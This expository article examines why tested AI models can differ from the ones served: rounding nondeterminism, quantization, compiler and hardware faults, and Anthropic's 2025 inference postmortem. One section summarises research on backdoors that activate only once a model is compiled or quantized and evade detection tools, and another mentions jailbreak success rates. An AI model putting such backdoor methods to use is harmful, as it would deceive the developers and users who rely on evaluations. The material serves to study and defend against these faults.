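The answer to the third question depends on the network. For small networks in 32-bit arithmetic, the analogue is direct, because error bounds and fixed-point arithmetic work with overhead that is often acceptable. For large networks, and for the 16-bit and 8-bit formats common on AI chips, the analogue is only partial, because the available bounds become too loose to prove anything.

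Safety claims about large language models rest mainly on tests, not on proofs about real numbers. These tests run in floating point, so their results include the rounding errors of the machine that ran them. But users may get their answers from a different machine, where the same weights can produce different outputs.

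## From a model's weights to the numbers its servers compute

A developer can compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the evaluated model and the deployed one use the same file of weights. The two can still give different answers, because the weights define a mathematical function but the answers also depend on the processor, the number format, the software that does the arithmetic, and how many other people are using the service at that moment.

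A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine the tokens' probabilities. Most services then pick a token at random according to these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. At temperature zero the service always takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. In practice, the same question often gets different answers even at temperature zero, although greedy decoding should always produce the same one.

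### How other people's requests change an answer

Each score depends on long sums, and rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. The rounding is coarse because servers commonly use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 7 bits for the fraction, in which neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 1/128 apart.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that a language model's answers vary because the order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers can depend on the size of the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. It argues against the popular explanation that the GPU's parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) gives a version of that explanation. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same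 result each time, because the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation, add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch size.

Suppose a GPU has 100 cores. With 200 requests in the batch, a kernel can give each request's sum to a single core, which adds the numbers from first to last. With only 10 requests, that would leave 90 cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum into ten parts and combines the subtotals. Both methods are correct, but they round differently. The number of requests changes from moment to moment, so a user who repeats a question can get a different answer.

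Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The lab got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 had "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight had "New York City".

A kernel is batch-invariant if it adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. These kernels are slower because they can't use the fastest arrangement for each batch. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 42 seconds instead of 26. Thinking Machines Lab had done little to optimise its kernels, so the unavoidable slowdown is probably smaller. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*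 (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving models, adopted the method within weeks.

### From a rounding error to a different text

A rounding error changes the chosen token only if the two best candidates are nearly tied. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often such near-ties occur in three small models. The median gap between the top two scores ranged from 4 to 19 across the models. A gap of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as likely as the runner-up. But at about 1% of positions the gap was below 0.1, which makes the top token at most about 1.1 times as likely. Moving the same model to another type of GPU typically changed the gap by 0.063.

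By the margin rule, a token stays the same if the gap exceeds the change. Greater precision makes the change smaller, which reduces flips but does not eliminate them. The share of positions with a gap below a given small size is roughly proportional to that size, so rounding errors a tenth as large cause about a tenth as many flips.

Even rare flips add up over a long text. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of flipping, the chance that a text of 1,000 tokens diverges somewhere is

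1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

The chance of at least one flipped token is about 10% for 100 tokens and more than 99.99% for 10,000 tokens. A single flip can change the rest of the output, because the model generates every later token from text that includes the flipped one.

Real flips cluster where the model has two good ways to continue, so they are not independent. At a constant risk of 0.1% per token, about 10% of the Feynman texts would have diverged within the first 102 tokens, but none did. The risk also varies between texts. If half of all texts had no risk and the other half had a risk of 0.2% per token, the average would still be 0.1%, but only 43% of texts would diverge. Cooper and colleagues found that the formula typically predicted 1.5 times as much divergence as they observed.

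Divergent text need not be worse text. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct.

### Accuracy and length on different hardware

Yuan and colleagues tested whether such differences affect scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of the scores across the settings in bfloat16. The first two models are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of mathematics problems.

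| Model | Accuracy on AIME'24 (points) | Accuracy on MATH500 (points) | Answer length on AIME'24 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 1.0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 1.6 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0.8 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0.9 | 119 |

The 9.2-point variation partly reflects the small size of AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model varied by one point. Still, even though the model always took the top-scoring token, its AIME'24 score varied about as much as if it had solved each problem with an independent probability of 50%, which would give a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or 9.1 points.

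With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on AIME'24 disappeared for all four models. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend using 32-bit arithmetic when reporting a single greedy run, and otherwise reporting the average of several random runs with error bars.

The texts change far more often than the scores. Cooper and colleagues compared three types of GPU on 12 combinations of model and test. At least two of the GPUs produced different texts for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the combination. On a single GPU, changing the batch altered 6% to 25% of texts in ten of the combinations and none in the other two. The researchers also had to remove the effect of one model's standard template, which inserts the current date into the prompt, so a test that ran past midnight compared answers to different prompts.

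### Divergence from a single kernel

Changing the GPU replaces many kernels at once, but in *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) changed only one. Chen kept the GPU, weights and serving program the same and switched between two kernels that multiply matrices of 8-bit integers. None of the 64 texts matched between the two kernels. In smaller repeat runs, each kernel reproduced its own texts exactly, so neither was random.

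The kernels add the products as 32-bit integers. Such sums are exact in any order unless they overflow, and Chen ruled out overflow. The difference must therefore arise afterwards, when each kernel multiplies the sum by two scale factors, a and b, and rounds the result to bfloat16. One correct kernel might compute (sum × a) × b and another sum × (a × b). When Chen gave both kernels identical inputs, about five values in a million differed, none by more than one bfloat16 step.

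Chen then replaced the weights' scale factors with powers of two, because multiplying by a power of two normally causes no rounding. All 24 texts in this test matched. The change is a diagnostic rather than a proposed repair, since Chen did not measure how it affects answer quality.

Cooper and colleagues also traced a flipped token to a single kernel. They wrote matrix kernels whose order of addition depends only on the sizes of the matrices, so every GPU adds in the same order. With these kernels, only one problem in all 12 combinations still got different texts. The cause was a kernel they had not replaced, in the first layer on one type of GPU. It shifted values by about 0.00000006, which flipped one token out of 381,426 but did not change the final answer. None of these kernels is faulty, unlike the token-selection operation at Anthropic that in 2025 sometimes missed the top-scoring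 token.

### What quantization does to the answers

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and time, so the served network would differ from the evaluated one even if the servers' arithmetic were exact.

How much this lowers quality depends on the number of bits and on the task. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, had a second language model rate answers from 1 to 7 without being told which version wrote them. To check the rater, Kaplan first compared two ordinary runs of the unmodified 16-bit model, and their average ratings differed by only 0.05. A 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B was equivalent to the original within 0.3 points. A 3-bit version lost 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems, 0.5 on English prose, 0.9 on Chinese and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics. Each figure is uncertain by about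 0.3, so the gap between English and Chinese could be chance, but the gap between the two kinds of mathematics is clear. The same 3-bit method lowered a Llama model's overall rating by 1.8 points and the Qwen model's by 0.7, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another.

A compressed model can also keep the same average score while many of its answers change. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons of a compressed model and its original on the same questions. The share of questions that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right was typically about five times the change in score. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these the models got different questions right. These are observations of public records, so they do not show that quantization caused every change. A different batch or GPU could have caused some of them.

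If a model starts to answer one dangerous request and starts to refuse another, its refusal rate stays the same, so a safety evaluation that measures only that rate will not detect the change.

The number of changed answers also determines how large a test must be. To have an 80% chance of confirming that two equally accurate models score within m of each other, a tester needs about

n = d × (2.49/m)²

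questions, where d is the share of questions that only one of the models gets right. Singh's median for d was 12%, which gives 1,855 questions for a margin of 2 percentage points. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None had stated a margin in advance.

### A 90% guarantee that covered 64%

Conformal prediction returns a set of candidate answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The developer runs the model on questions with known answers and finds a probability threshold that the right answer exceeds on 90% of them. In use, the method returns every answer above the threshold. The guarantee holds only if the model assigns probabilities the same way in use as it did during this calibration.

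A change of temperature alone can break the guarantee. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and the threshold is 10%, so the method returns all three. At half the temperature, the probabilities are about 82%, 9% and 9%, so the method returns only the first answer and misses the right one if it was either of the others.

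*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models at three levels of precision and four temperatures. It fixed the deployed setting at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, and aimed for 90% coverage. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, calibrating in the deployed setting gave 90% coverage, while calibrating in the other settings gave 64% on average and 51% at worst.

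These figures combine both kinds of change, and temperature was a main cause, so they do not measure the effect of quantization alone. The results also varied by task. On a test of choosing actions for a mobile phone, average coverage stayed within a few points of 90%.

A developer can calibrate in every setting that might occur and use the most cautious threshold. This restored the coverage in nearly all cases, but on MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, the sets then averaged six to nine answers. Most sets were nearly as large when the settings matched, so on this test a user learns little from the guarantee even when it holds.

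### One recipe, two sets of weights

Users of open models often download a quantized file made by someone other than the model's developer. The developer may have signed the original weights, but that signature does not cover the quantized file. Liu and Tsai (2026) asked in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* whether an outsider could repeat the quantization and get the same file.

In one experiment, quantizing a model into four formats on both an ARM computer and an x86 computer produced different weights in three of the formats. For those three, the program divides the weights into blocks and searches for the scale factor that best fits each block. The search repeatedly computes expressions of the form a × b + c. The compiler had fused the multiplication and addition into one operation on the ARM machine, so each result was rounded once, but they were separate operations on the x86 machine,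 so it was rounded twice. Where two scale factors fitted almost equally well, this difference in rounding led to different scale factors on the two machines, and so to different stored weights.

One compiler flag that forbids the fusing made all four formats identical on both machines. Quality was tested in only one format, where any loss was too small to distinguish from zero.

Publishers rarely give enough information for such a check. Among 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models, none recorded the full build environment. Liu and Tsai could reproduce only one of eight files from one publisher using the published description. After they supplied the compiler setting and the precision of each part of the network, they reproduced seven on x86. They could not recompute the statistics that the quantization program uses to identify the most important weights, so a publisher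 has to share those directly.

An exact match is valuable because an attacker can hide changes within any tolerance. If honest copies can differ, a verifier has to accept small differences, and Liu and Tsai estimate that random-looking changes to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as honest variation. However, attackers can build models that misbehave only after quantization, and an exact match does not reveal them.

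### The same name at another provider

Several companies may serve an open model under the same name, each with its own hardware, precision and serving program. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues that kept the weights, prompts, precision and hardware fixed and changed only the serving program. One reasoning model's score on GSM8K varied by 16.6 percentage points across five programs.

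The same study also measured jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Their success rate varied by 8.9 points on identical weights. Pape and colleagues attribute the differences in their study partly to the programs' default settings and partly to numerical drift, so rounding may explain only some of the 8.9 points. OpenAI's researchers likewise suspected that generating replies with different software caused most of their largest errors in forecasting misbehaviour.

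A company serving its own model can also change the model itself without asking its customers, as Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. They cite a test of whether GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers. GPT-4 was right 84% of the time at first but only 51% three months later, and no public record showed what had changed.

To check for substitution, customers can collect many answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. Comparing texts word for word doesn't work, because an honest provider with a different GPU would often fail. Kaplan mentions that Gao and colleagues used the statistical method to detect quantization in 2024. Chen also lists DiFR, which checks a provider's tokens or a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers, and a method that identifies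 which system produced an output. A statistical test can show that something has changed, but not whether the change does harm. A provider that switches to a cheaper model only at busy times could also pass a test run at a quiet time.

### What developers and customers can check

When the evaluation and the service use different inference stacks, the evidence is about a different computation from the one the claim covers. Usually the only link between the evidence and the claim is the model's name or the fingerprint of its weights, and neither identifies the kernels, the batch size or the temperature. The answer to the first two of the three questions is therefore yes.

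A developer who controls the servers can deal with rounding differences the same way engineers make software reproducible, by fixing or recording everything that affects the result. Batch-invariant kernels gave 1,000 identical texts, and one compiler flag gave identical weights. If the loss of speed is too great, the developer can instead run the evaluations repeatedly on the production stack and report the spread of results.

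Quantizing a large language model is only partly like changing the number format in a control program. An engineer who changes the format can often bound the resulting error and check it against a margin. No useful bound of this kind exists for the text a language model produces, so the developer has to evaluate the quantized model as a new one, with enough questions to detect both right answers that become wrong and wrong answers that become right.

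The analogue is also partial for a service's customers, who can't inspect the stack or fix its settings. Their statistical tests cover only the prompts and times they chose.

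## From source code to machine code

Engineers write source code, review it and prove it correct, but a processor runs the machine code that a compiler makes from it. The kernels in an inference stack go through compilers too.

A C compiler is meant to produce machine code that does something the C standard allows for the source program. This is a refinement condition, α(C) ⊆ A, where A is the set of runs the standard allows and C is what the machine code can do. The map α keeps a program's inputs and outputs and discards how long it takes. The standard places no requirement on what happens when a program does something classed as undefined behaviour, such as reading from address zero. The 1999 standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour. If a program does any of them, A contains every possible run, so no compiler can violate the condition.

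A property proved of the source code may not hold for the machine code if the compiler fails to meet its correctness guarantee, the program has undefined behaviour, or the guarantee never covered that property.

### Random programs against 11 compilers

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) looked for compiler bugs with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program avoids undefined behaviour and prints one number that summarises its result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers. This method, called differential testing, doesn't require knowing the right answer, because if two compilers disagree, at least one is wrong. It would miss an error that every compiler shared, but they never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.

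"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (Yang et al., 2011) describes three years of testing in which more than 325 bugs were reported to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Of the 66 GCC bugs that could be traced to a part of the compiler, 49 were in the general optimiser.

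The most common cause was a faulty safety check. A compiler can shorten "x = a or x < b" to "x < b" if a is less than b. One version of LLVM wrongly shortened "x = 0 or x < −3" to "x < −3" because it compared 0 and −3 as unsigned numbers. The bits for −3 represent 4,294,967,293 as an unsigned 32-bit number, so 0 counted as smaller. When x was 0, the program got "false" instead of "true".

Such errors are rare. On a million random programs, the wrong-code rate was 0.0054% for the newest GCC tested and 0.0002% for the newest LLVM. By then, developers had fixed many of the bugs Csmith found, and random programs are unlike ordinary ones, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday code. But on at least eight occasions, other people independently reported a wrong-code bug that Csmith had found.

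The compilers' own test suites had missed these bugs, though they probably ran the faulty lines. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's test suite raised line coverage of the compiler only from 75.1% to 75.6%.

### The null check that GCC deleted

In 2009 a driver in the Linux kernel contained these lines:

```
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun) return POLLERR;
```

Here tun is a pointer, the address of some data. It can also be null, which means the address is zero and there is no data. The first line reads a field at that address, and the second returns an error if tun is null.

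GCC removed the null check on the second line. If tun is not null, the check does nothing. If tun is null, the first line has already caused undefined behaviour, so the standard allows anything afterwards, including skipping the check. Machine code without the check is therefore correct in both cases.

Reading from address zero normally causes a crash. *A new fascinating Linux kernel vulnerability* (Zdrnja, 2009) reports an explanation from Brad Spengler, who wrote the exploit, that an attacker could first place their own memory at that address. The read then succeeded, no check followed, and the kernel went on to use data the attacker controlled. Zdrnja thought almost anyone reviewing the source code would miss the problem, though the fix is simply to check tun before using it.

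The official record of the vulnerability, MITRE's *CVE-2009-1897* (2009), covers only kernels built without a GCC option that keeps such checks. According to a bug report at Gentoo (2009), a Linux distribution, kernel developers then prepared a patch to turn the option on. With the option on, GCC guarantees more than the C standard requires.

Lecture slides from the University of Washington classify such deletions as legal optimisations, not compiler bugs. They are also common. MIT CSAIL's *Optimization-unstable code* describes a tool that searches for code a compiler may discard in this way. Developers confirmed and fixed 160 bugs that the tool found in widely used systems. Csmith could not have found any of them, because its test programs avoid undefined behaviour.

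### Kyber's secret-dependent branch

Cryptographic code should take the same time to run whatever the secret is, because an attacker may be able to measure that time. Programmers therefore avoid branches (points where a program takes one path or another) that depend on secret data.

The reference code for Kyber, the algorithm on which ML-KEM is based, turns each bit of a secret message into either 0 or 1665. To avoid a branch, it makes a mask of all zeros if the bit is 0 and all ones if it is 1, then combines the mask with 1665:

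bit 0: 000…0 AND 1665 = 0
bit 1: 111…1 AND 1665 = 1665

In 2024 Antoon Purnal of the security company PQShield reported that Clang, LLVM's C compiler, replaced the mask with a branch on the secret bit under some optimisation settings. The compiled code still produced the same results, but its running time now depended on the secret bit, and Purnal showed that an attacker could use the timing to recover the secret key.

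The program had no undefined behaviour, and Clang compiled it correctly. C does not specify how long an operation takes, so the constant-time property was lost even though the refinement was correct. More generally, a correct refinement may not preserve confidentiality. Kyber's developers moved the selection into a function in a separate file, so that Clang could not infer that the mask had only two possible values. This fix works only as long as no compiler optimises across the two files.

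### CompCert's theorem

Proving the compiler itself correct can prevent the kind of failure Csmith found. CompCert is a C compiler that its developers wrote mostly in Coq, a language for machine-checked proofs. Leroy (2014), in *Compiler verification for fun and profit*, gives its main theorem, which in words is:

if CompCert compiles program p to assembly program t without an error, then for every behaviour b of t, p has a behaviour b′ such that b is the same as b′ or improves on it

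A program's behaviour consists of its inputs and outputs in order, and whether it finishes, runs forever or hits undefined behaviour. The behaviour b of the compiled program t "improves" the behaviour b′ of the source program p if the two match, except that t may do anything after the point where p hits undefined behaviour.

The theorem applies only when CompCert successfully compiles the program. It guarantees nothing after undefined behaviour, so CompCert could delete the Linux check without violating it. Its definition of behaviour also excludes running time, so the branch in Kyber would not violate it either.

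Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert. They found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code, all in the unproved part that first reads the source. One affected the expression −1 <= (1 && x), which is always true because the right-hand side is 0 or 1. CompCert compared the two sides as unsigned numbers, which made −1 the largest possible value, so the result was false. Two more bugs put −44,432 into a 16-bit field whose minimum is −32,768, but the assembler, the tool that turns assembly into machine code, rejected the result. Yang and colleagues found none of the optimiser bugs that they found in every other compiler they tested. The developers later extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

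John Regehr, who helped write Csmith, later ran a million programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert and found no wrong code. By the 3/n rule, a million runs without an error put the error rate below about three in a million for programs like Csmith's. With their optimisers off, Clang also passed both runs and GCC failed once, so CompCert was not clearly more reliable. But CompCert's code is faster than their unoptimised code, and Regehr expected both to miscompile a few of the programs with their optimisers on.

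### What the proof takes on trust

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews everything the theorem depends on but does not prove, in the official version of the compiler and in two variants.

| Part outside the proof | Faults found |
|---|---|
| The formal description of C, and the unproved steps that read the source | An array got 3 bytes instead of 4, because CompCert used the size of the wrong variable |
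| Coq's proof checker, and the tools that turn Coq code into a running compiler | None known to have caused wrong code |
| Expansion of compound instructions into real ones | Some memory copies were wrong on four types of processor |
| Printing of instructions as text | One variant printed "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result |
| The assembler and linker, which come from other suppliers | None listed |
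| Conventions for exchanging data with code from other compilers | None listed, but nobody has formalised them |

Most of the bugs were in the expansion and printing of instructions. Monniaux and Boulmé consider them ordinary programming mistakes that systematic testing could catch. They note that academic researchers often concentrate instead on eliminating both the axioms that connect the proof to unproved code and the tool that turns Coq code into a running compiler, and that this work may not be the most pressing need.

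Some of the mistakes were harmless only by luck. The formal description of several instructions omitted registers (the processor's own storage slots) that those instructions overwrite. CompCert kept nothing important in those registers, but a developer could have added an optimisation that did, proved it correct against this description, and still produced wrong code.

CompCert 2.4 had a different kind of fault, which appeared when people compiled files separately. In one example, a file sets x to 1, writes 0 to the address in a pointer, and prints x + x. A second file makes the pointer refer to x, so the program should print 0. It printed 2 because CompCert's analysis of read-only data was wrong when it processed the first file alone, and the program used the old value of x. CompCert's correctness theorem at that time covered only programs compiled as a single unit.

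Researchers found this bug while extending the proof to separately compiled files, which version 2.7 covers. They also found that one of the proof's axioms, about helper functions that convert numbers, was false. A program that defined its own function with a helper's name could turn 5.0 into 3. Monniaux and Boulmé conclude that no known problem was in the verified parts. These two bugs fit that conclusion only if the verified parts exclude the proof's assumptions.

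The proofs of a verified program and a verified compiler may also assume different meanings for the source language. Gernot Heiser, who led the design of the verified operating system kernel seL4, argued against compiling it with CompCert, a verified C compiler, because of this risk. He preferred to check GCC's output for the kernel directly, a method called translation validation.

### Claude's missing tokens

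AI companies also depend on compilers, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* shows. It describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them. The XLA compiler translates the programs for TPUs.

To write each token, the server typically keeps the most likely candidates that together have 99% or 99.9% of the probability, and picks one at random. Each model is spread over many chips, so finding these candidates means sorting numbers stored on different chips.

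In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added a workaround. It traced the cause the following August. The program computed probabilities in bfloat16, but XLA converted some operations to 32 bits, which TPUs handle faster. Different operations could then give different results for which token was most probable. As a simplified example, suppose the top token's probability is 0.501, which bfloat16 rounds to 0.5. If one operation computes the maximum as 0.501, and a second uses the rounded value and keeps only tokens that reach the maximum, the second discards the top token.

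An XLA setting that is on by default permits the extra precision, so this was not a compiler bug. Anthropic's program had relied on an agreement between operations that XLA did not guarantee.

In late August Anthropic deployed code that fixed the mismatch. Anthropic also removed the workaround, which it believed was no longer necessary. But the workaround had been hiding a second fault, a compiler bug. To save time, the program found the most likely tokens with an operation called approximate top-k, which is allowed to make mistakes only among the least likely of those tokens. When compiled for TPUs, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token.

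The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same code worked correctly on ordinary processors. Anthropic withdrew the change and switched to an exact version of the operation, which was no longer as slow as it had once been.

### Three faults at once

Two other faults overlapped with the compiler bug.

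| Fault | Period in 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens | From 5 August; repairs began on 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers made unsuitable tokens likely | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in some English answers from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
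| Compiler bug in approximate top-k | From 25 or 26 August; withdrawn on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, and possible for some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 requests |

The 16% peak came from the routing fault and followed a routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers, and their later messages were likely to go there too. Anthropic gives no rate for the compiler bug.

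Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks and tried the change on a small group, but none of this revealed the faults. Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a fault that affects 0.8% of requests would lower a score by only 0.8 percentage points, well below the 2.9-point standard error of a 500-task comparison like the one worked out for Claude Code. A test at the wrong batch size would not have triggered the compiler bug.

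Users' complaints were also hard to interpret, because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

### A model that changes when compiled

Anthropic's faults were accidental, but Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, asked whether an attacker could exploit an unmodified compiler. Compilers for neural networks merge and reorder operations, which changes how results are rounded. The researchers compared three ordinary image classifiers before and after compilation, on 100 images each. The outputs differed by less than about a millionth, and the chosen labels always matched. By the 3/n rule, 100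 matches show only that labels differ on at most about 3% of similar images, and this bound doesn't cover images an attacker designs.

The researchers then built models that magnify these tiny differences when the input contains a particular trigger pattern. They tested six image classifiers with three compilers, on an ordinary processor and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label no more often than chance, and four attack-detection tools found nothing unusual. After compilation, the trigger worked on 96.6% to 100% of images, though the paper's abstract gives 100%. On images without the trigger, the two versions agreed at least 99.9% of the time, so a developer comparing them on ordinary images would see almost no difference.

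The attack also worked about 99% of the time on two small language models that classify text. The tests did not include large models that write text. Further training by the user weakened the attack but didn't remove it. In one case the success rate fell from 100% to 24%, compared with 10% for a clean model.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face without altering them. For 31, they found patterns that made the compiled model choose a different label from the original. They had searched for images on which the top two labels were almost tied, so that rounding could change which one the model chose, and the patterns covered a large part of each image. The result therefore shows that the compiled and original models are not equivalent, but it does not show that users often encounter the difference.

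### Checking the compiled version

When developers evaluate a model on one platform, or before compilation, and then serve a compiled version, their evidence comes from a different program than the one their claim is about. The answer to the first of the three questions is therefore yes. The answer to the second is also yes, because developers usually assume that the compiled version behaves the same, or check it with benchmarks too noisy to show a small fault.

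The engineering remedies work directly for single operations with an exact specification. There is only one correct list of the 50 largest numbers in a set, apart from ties, so engineers can run top-k on a TPU and an ordinary processor and treat any difference as a fault. They need to repeat this test at every batch size the service uses and whenever they remove a workaround. To address the precision mismatch, engineers can, like the Linux developers, change the compiler's settings or stop relying on behaviour it does not guarantee.

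The analogy with C compilers holds only partly for a whole neural network. Csmith works because a test program must print the same number whichever correct C compiler built it, but two correct compilations of a neural network may round differently and so produce different text. A theorem like CompCert's would require the compiled network to give exactly the same results as the original, which would rule out many of the optimisations that make compilation worthwhile. Chen and colleagues report that current methods for verifying neural network compilers target logical errors and do not handle rounding. Developers can evaluate the compiled model itself, which would probably reveal common faults, but not a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knows.

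## From instructions to physical hardware

A proof like CompCert's ends at assembly code, which a physical chip then has to carry out. The instruction set defines how each instruction changes the registers and memory. For example, "add" puts the sum of two registers into a third. Programmers can rely on these definitions without knowing how the chip works, and chip designers can arrange the circuits as they like if the results match them.

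The relation between instructions and hardware is again refinement. A is the set of runs the instruction set allows, and C is what the chip can physically do. The map α keeps the registers and memory and discards everything else, including voltages, instruction timing and the contents of the cache, a small fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. The contract can fail to protect software because the design contains a mistake, a particular chip is faulty, or something α discards turns out to matter.

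### Sixteen missing entries in the Pentium

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. The Pentium does a kind of long division. At each step it uses the leading bits of the divisor and remainder to look up the next digit of the answer in a table, then subtracts that digit times the divisor from the remainder. The digits run from −2 to 2, so a later digit can correct for an earlier one that was slightly too high or too low.

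Tom's Hardware's *30-year-old Pentium FDIV bug tracked down in the silicon* gives the table's size as 2,048 cells, five of which held 0 when they should have held 2. A division that reached one of these cells subtracted nothing instead of twice the divisor, and the remainder became too large for later digits to correct. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, quotes the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt on the worst known case:

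4,195,835 / 3,145,727 = 1.33382045 (correct)
4,195,835 / 3,145,727 = 1.333739 (Pentium)

Multiplying the Pentium's answer by the divisor gives about 4,195,579, which is 256 less than the dividend. Multiplying by a power of two only moves the binary point, so the division circuit handles the divisor, 3 × 2^20 − 1, like a number just below 3. Divisors just below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27 were most at risk.

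Intel estimated that the average user would meet the error once in 27,000 years, while IBM estimated once in 24 days. Their estimates for the same chip differed by a factor of about 400,000 because the companies made different assumptions about use. Rounding often turns an exact 3 into 2.999999, so ordinary calculations can reach the bad cells more often than random numbers do. Intel eventually agreed to replace the chips, at a cost of $475 million.

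Intel said a faulty script had left five entries out of the Pentium's division lookup table. Ken Shirriff, who examined the chip's circuits for *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), found 16 entries missing because of a mathematical mistake in the table's definition, though only five of them cause wrong answers. Comparing two of these chips would not have revealed the mistake, because both had the same table.

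### Processors that miscalculate without warning

A correct design can still produce a faulty chip. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes what Google's engineers call "mercurial" cores. A core is one of the separate processors on a chip, and a mercurial one occasionally gives a wrong result without any error message, a fault known as silent data corruption. Google found "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines" (quoted in SRE Weekly, *Issue #273*).

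One of these cores encrypted data wrongly but consistently. Decrypting on the same core gave back the original data, while decrypting on any other core gave gibberish. A test that encrypted data and then decrypted it on the faulty core would therefore have passed.

Facebook's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes how the company, now Meta, traced missing database rows to a faulty processor. The fault appeared when the system decompressed files, and a simple calculation wrongly returned 0, according to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*. Meta found such faults in about one device in a thousand and attributed them to the silicon, not to cosmic rays. That rate is about ten times the maximum that manufacturers aim for in commercial chips, which is 100 defective parts per million according to SIGARCH, a professional body for computer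 architects.

The best recent evidence on GPUs comes from *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance study of 23 defective GPUs from clusters that train language models. The study doesn't give the number of healthy GPUs in those clusters, so it provides no failure rate per GPU. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults, and about 40% emerged around a year after installation. The faults were in the circuits that do calculations, and they had no relation to the error counts from the memory's own protection.

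Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, because many faults appear only with a particular operation, number format or range of values. Zheng and colleagues tested matrix multiplication in six formats on four of the GPUs. Three gave wrong results in 32-bit arithmetic, but all four gave correct results in both 16-bit formats, so a 16-bit test would have passed them all. When the team replayed the training work that had exposed a fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

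When a computation raises an alarm, ByteDance now replays it exactly on the suspect GPUs and on a reference group, and looks for the first number that differs. The software must be deterministic, because otherwise ordinary rounding differences between healthy GPUs would hide a small fault.

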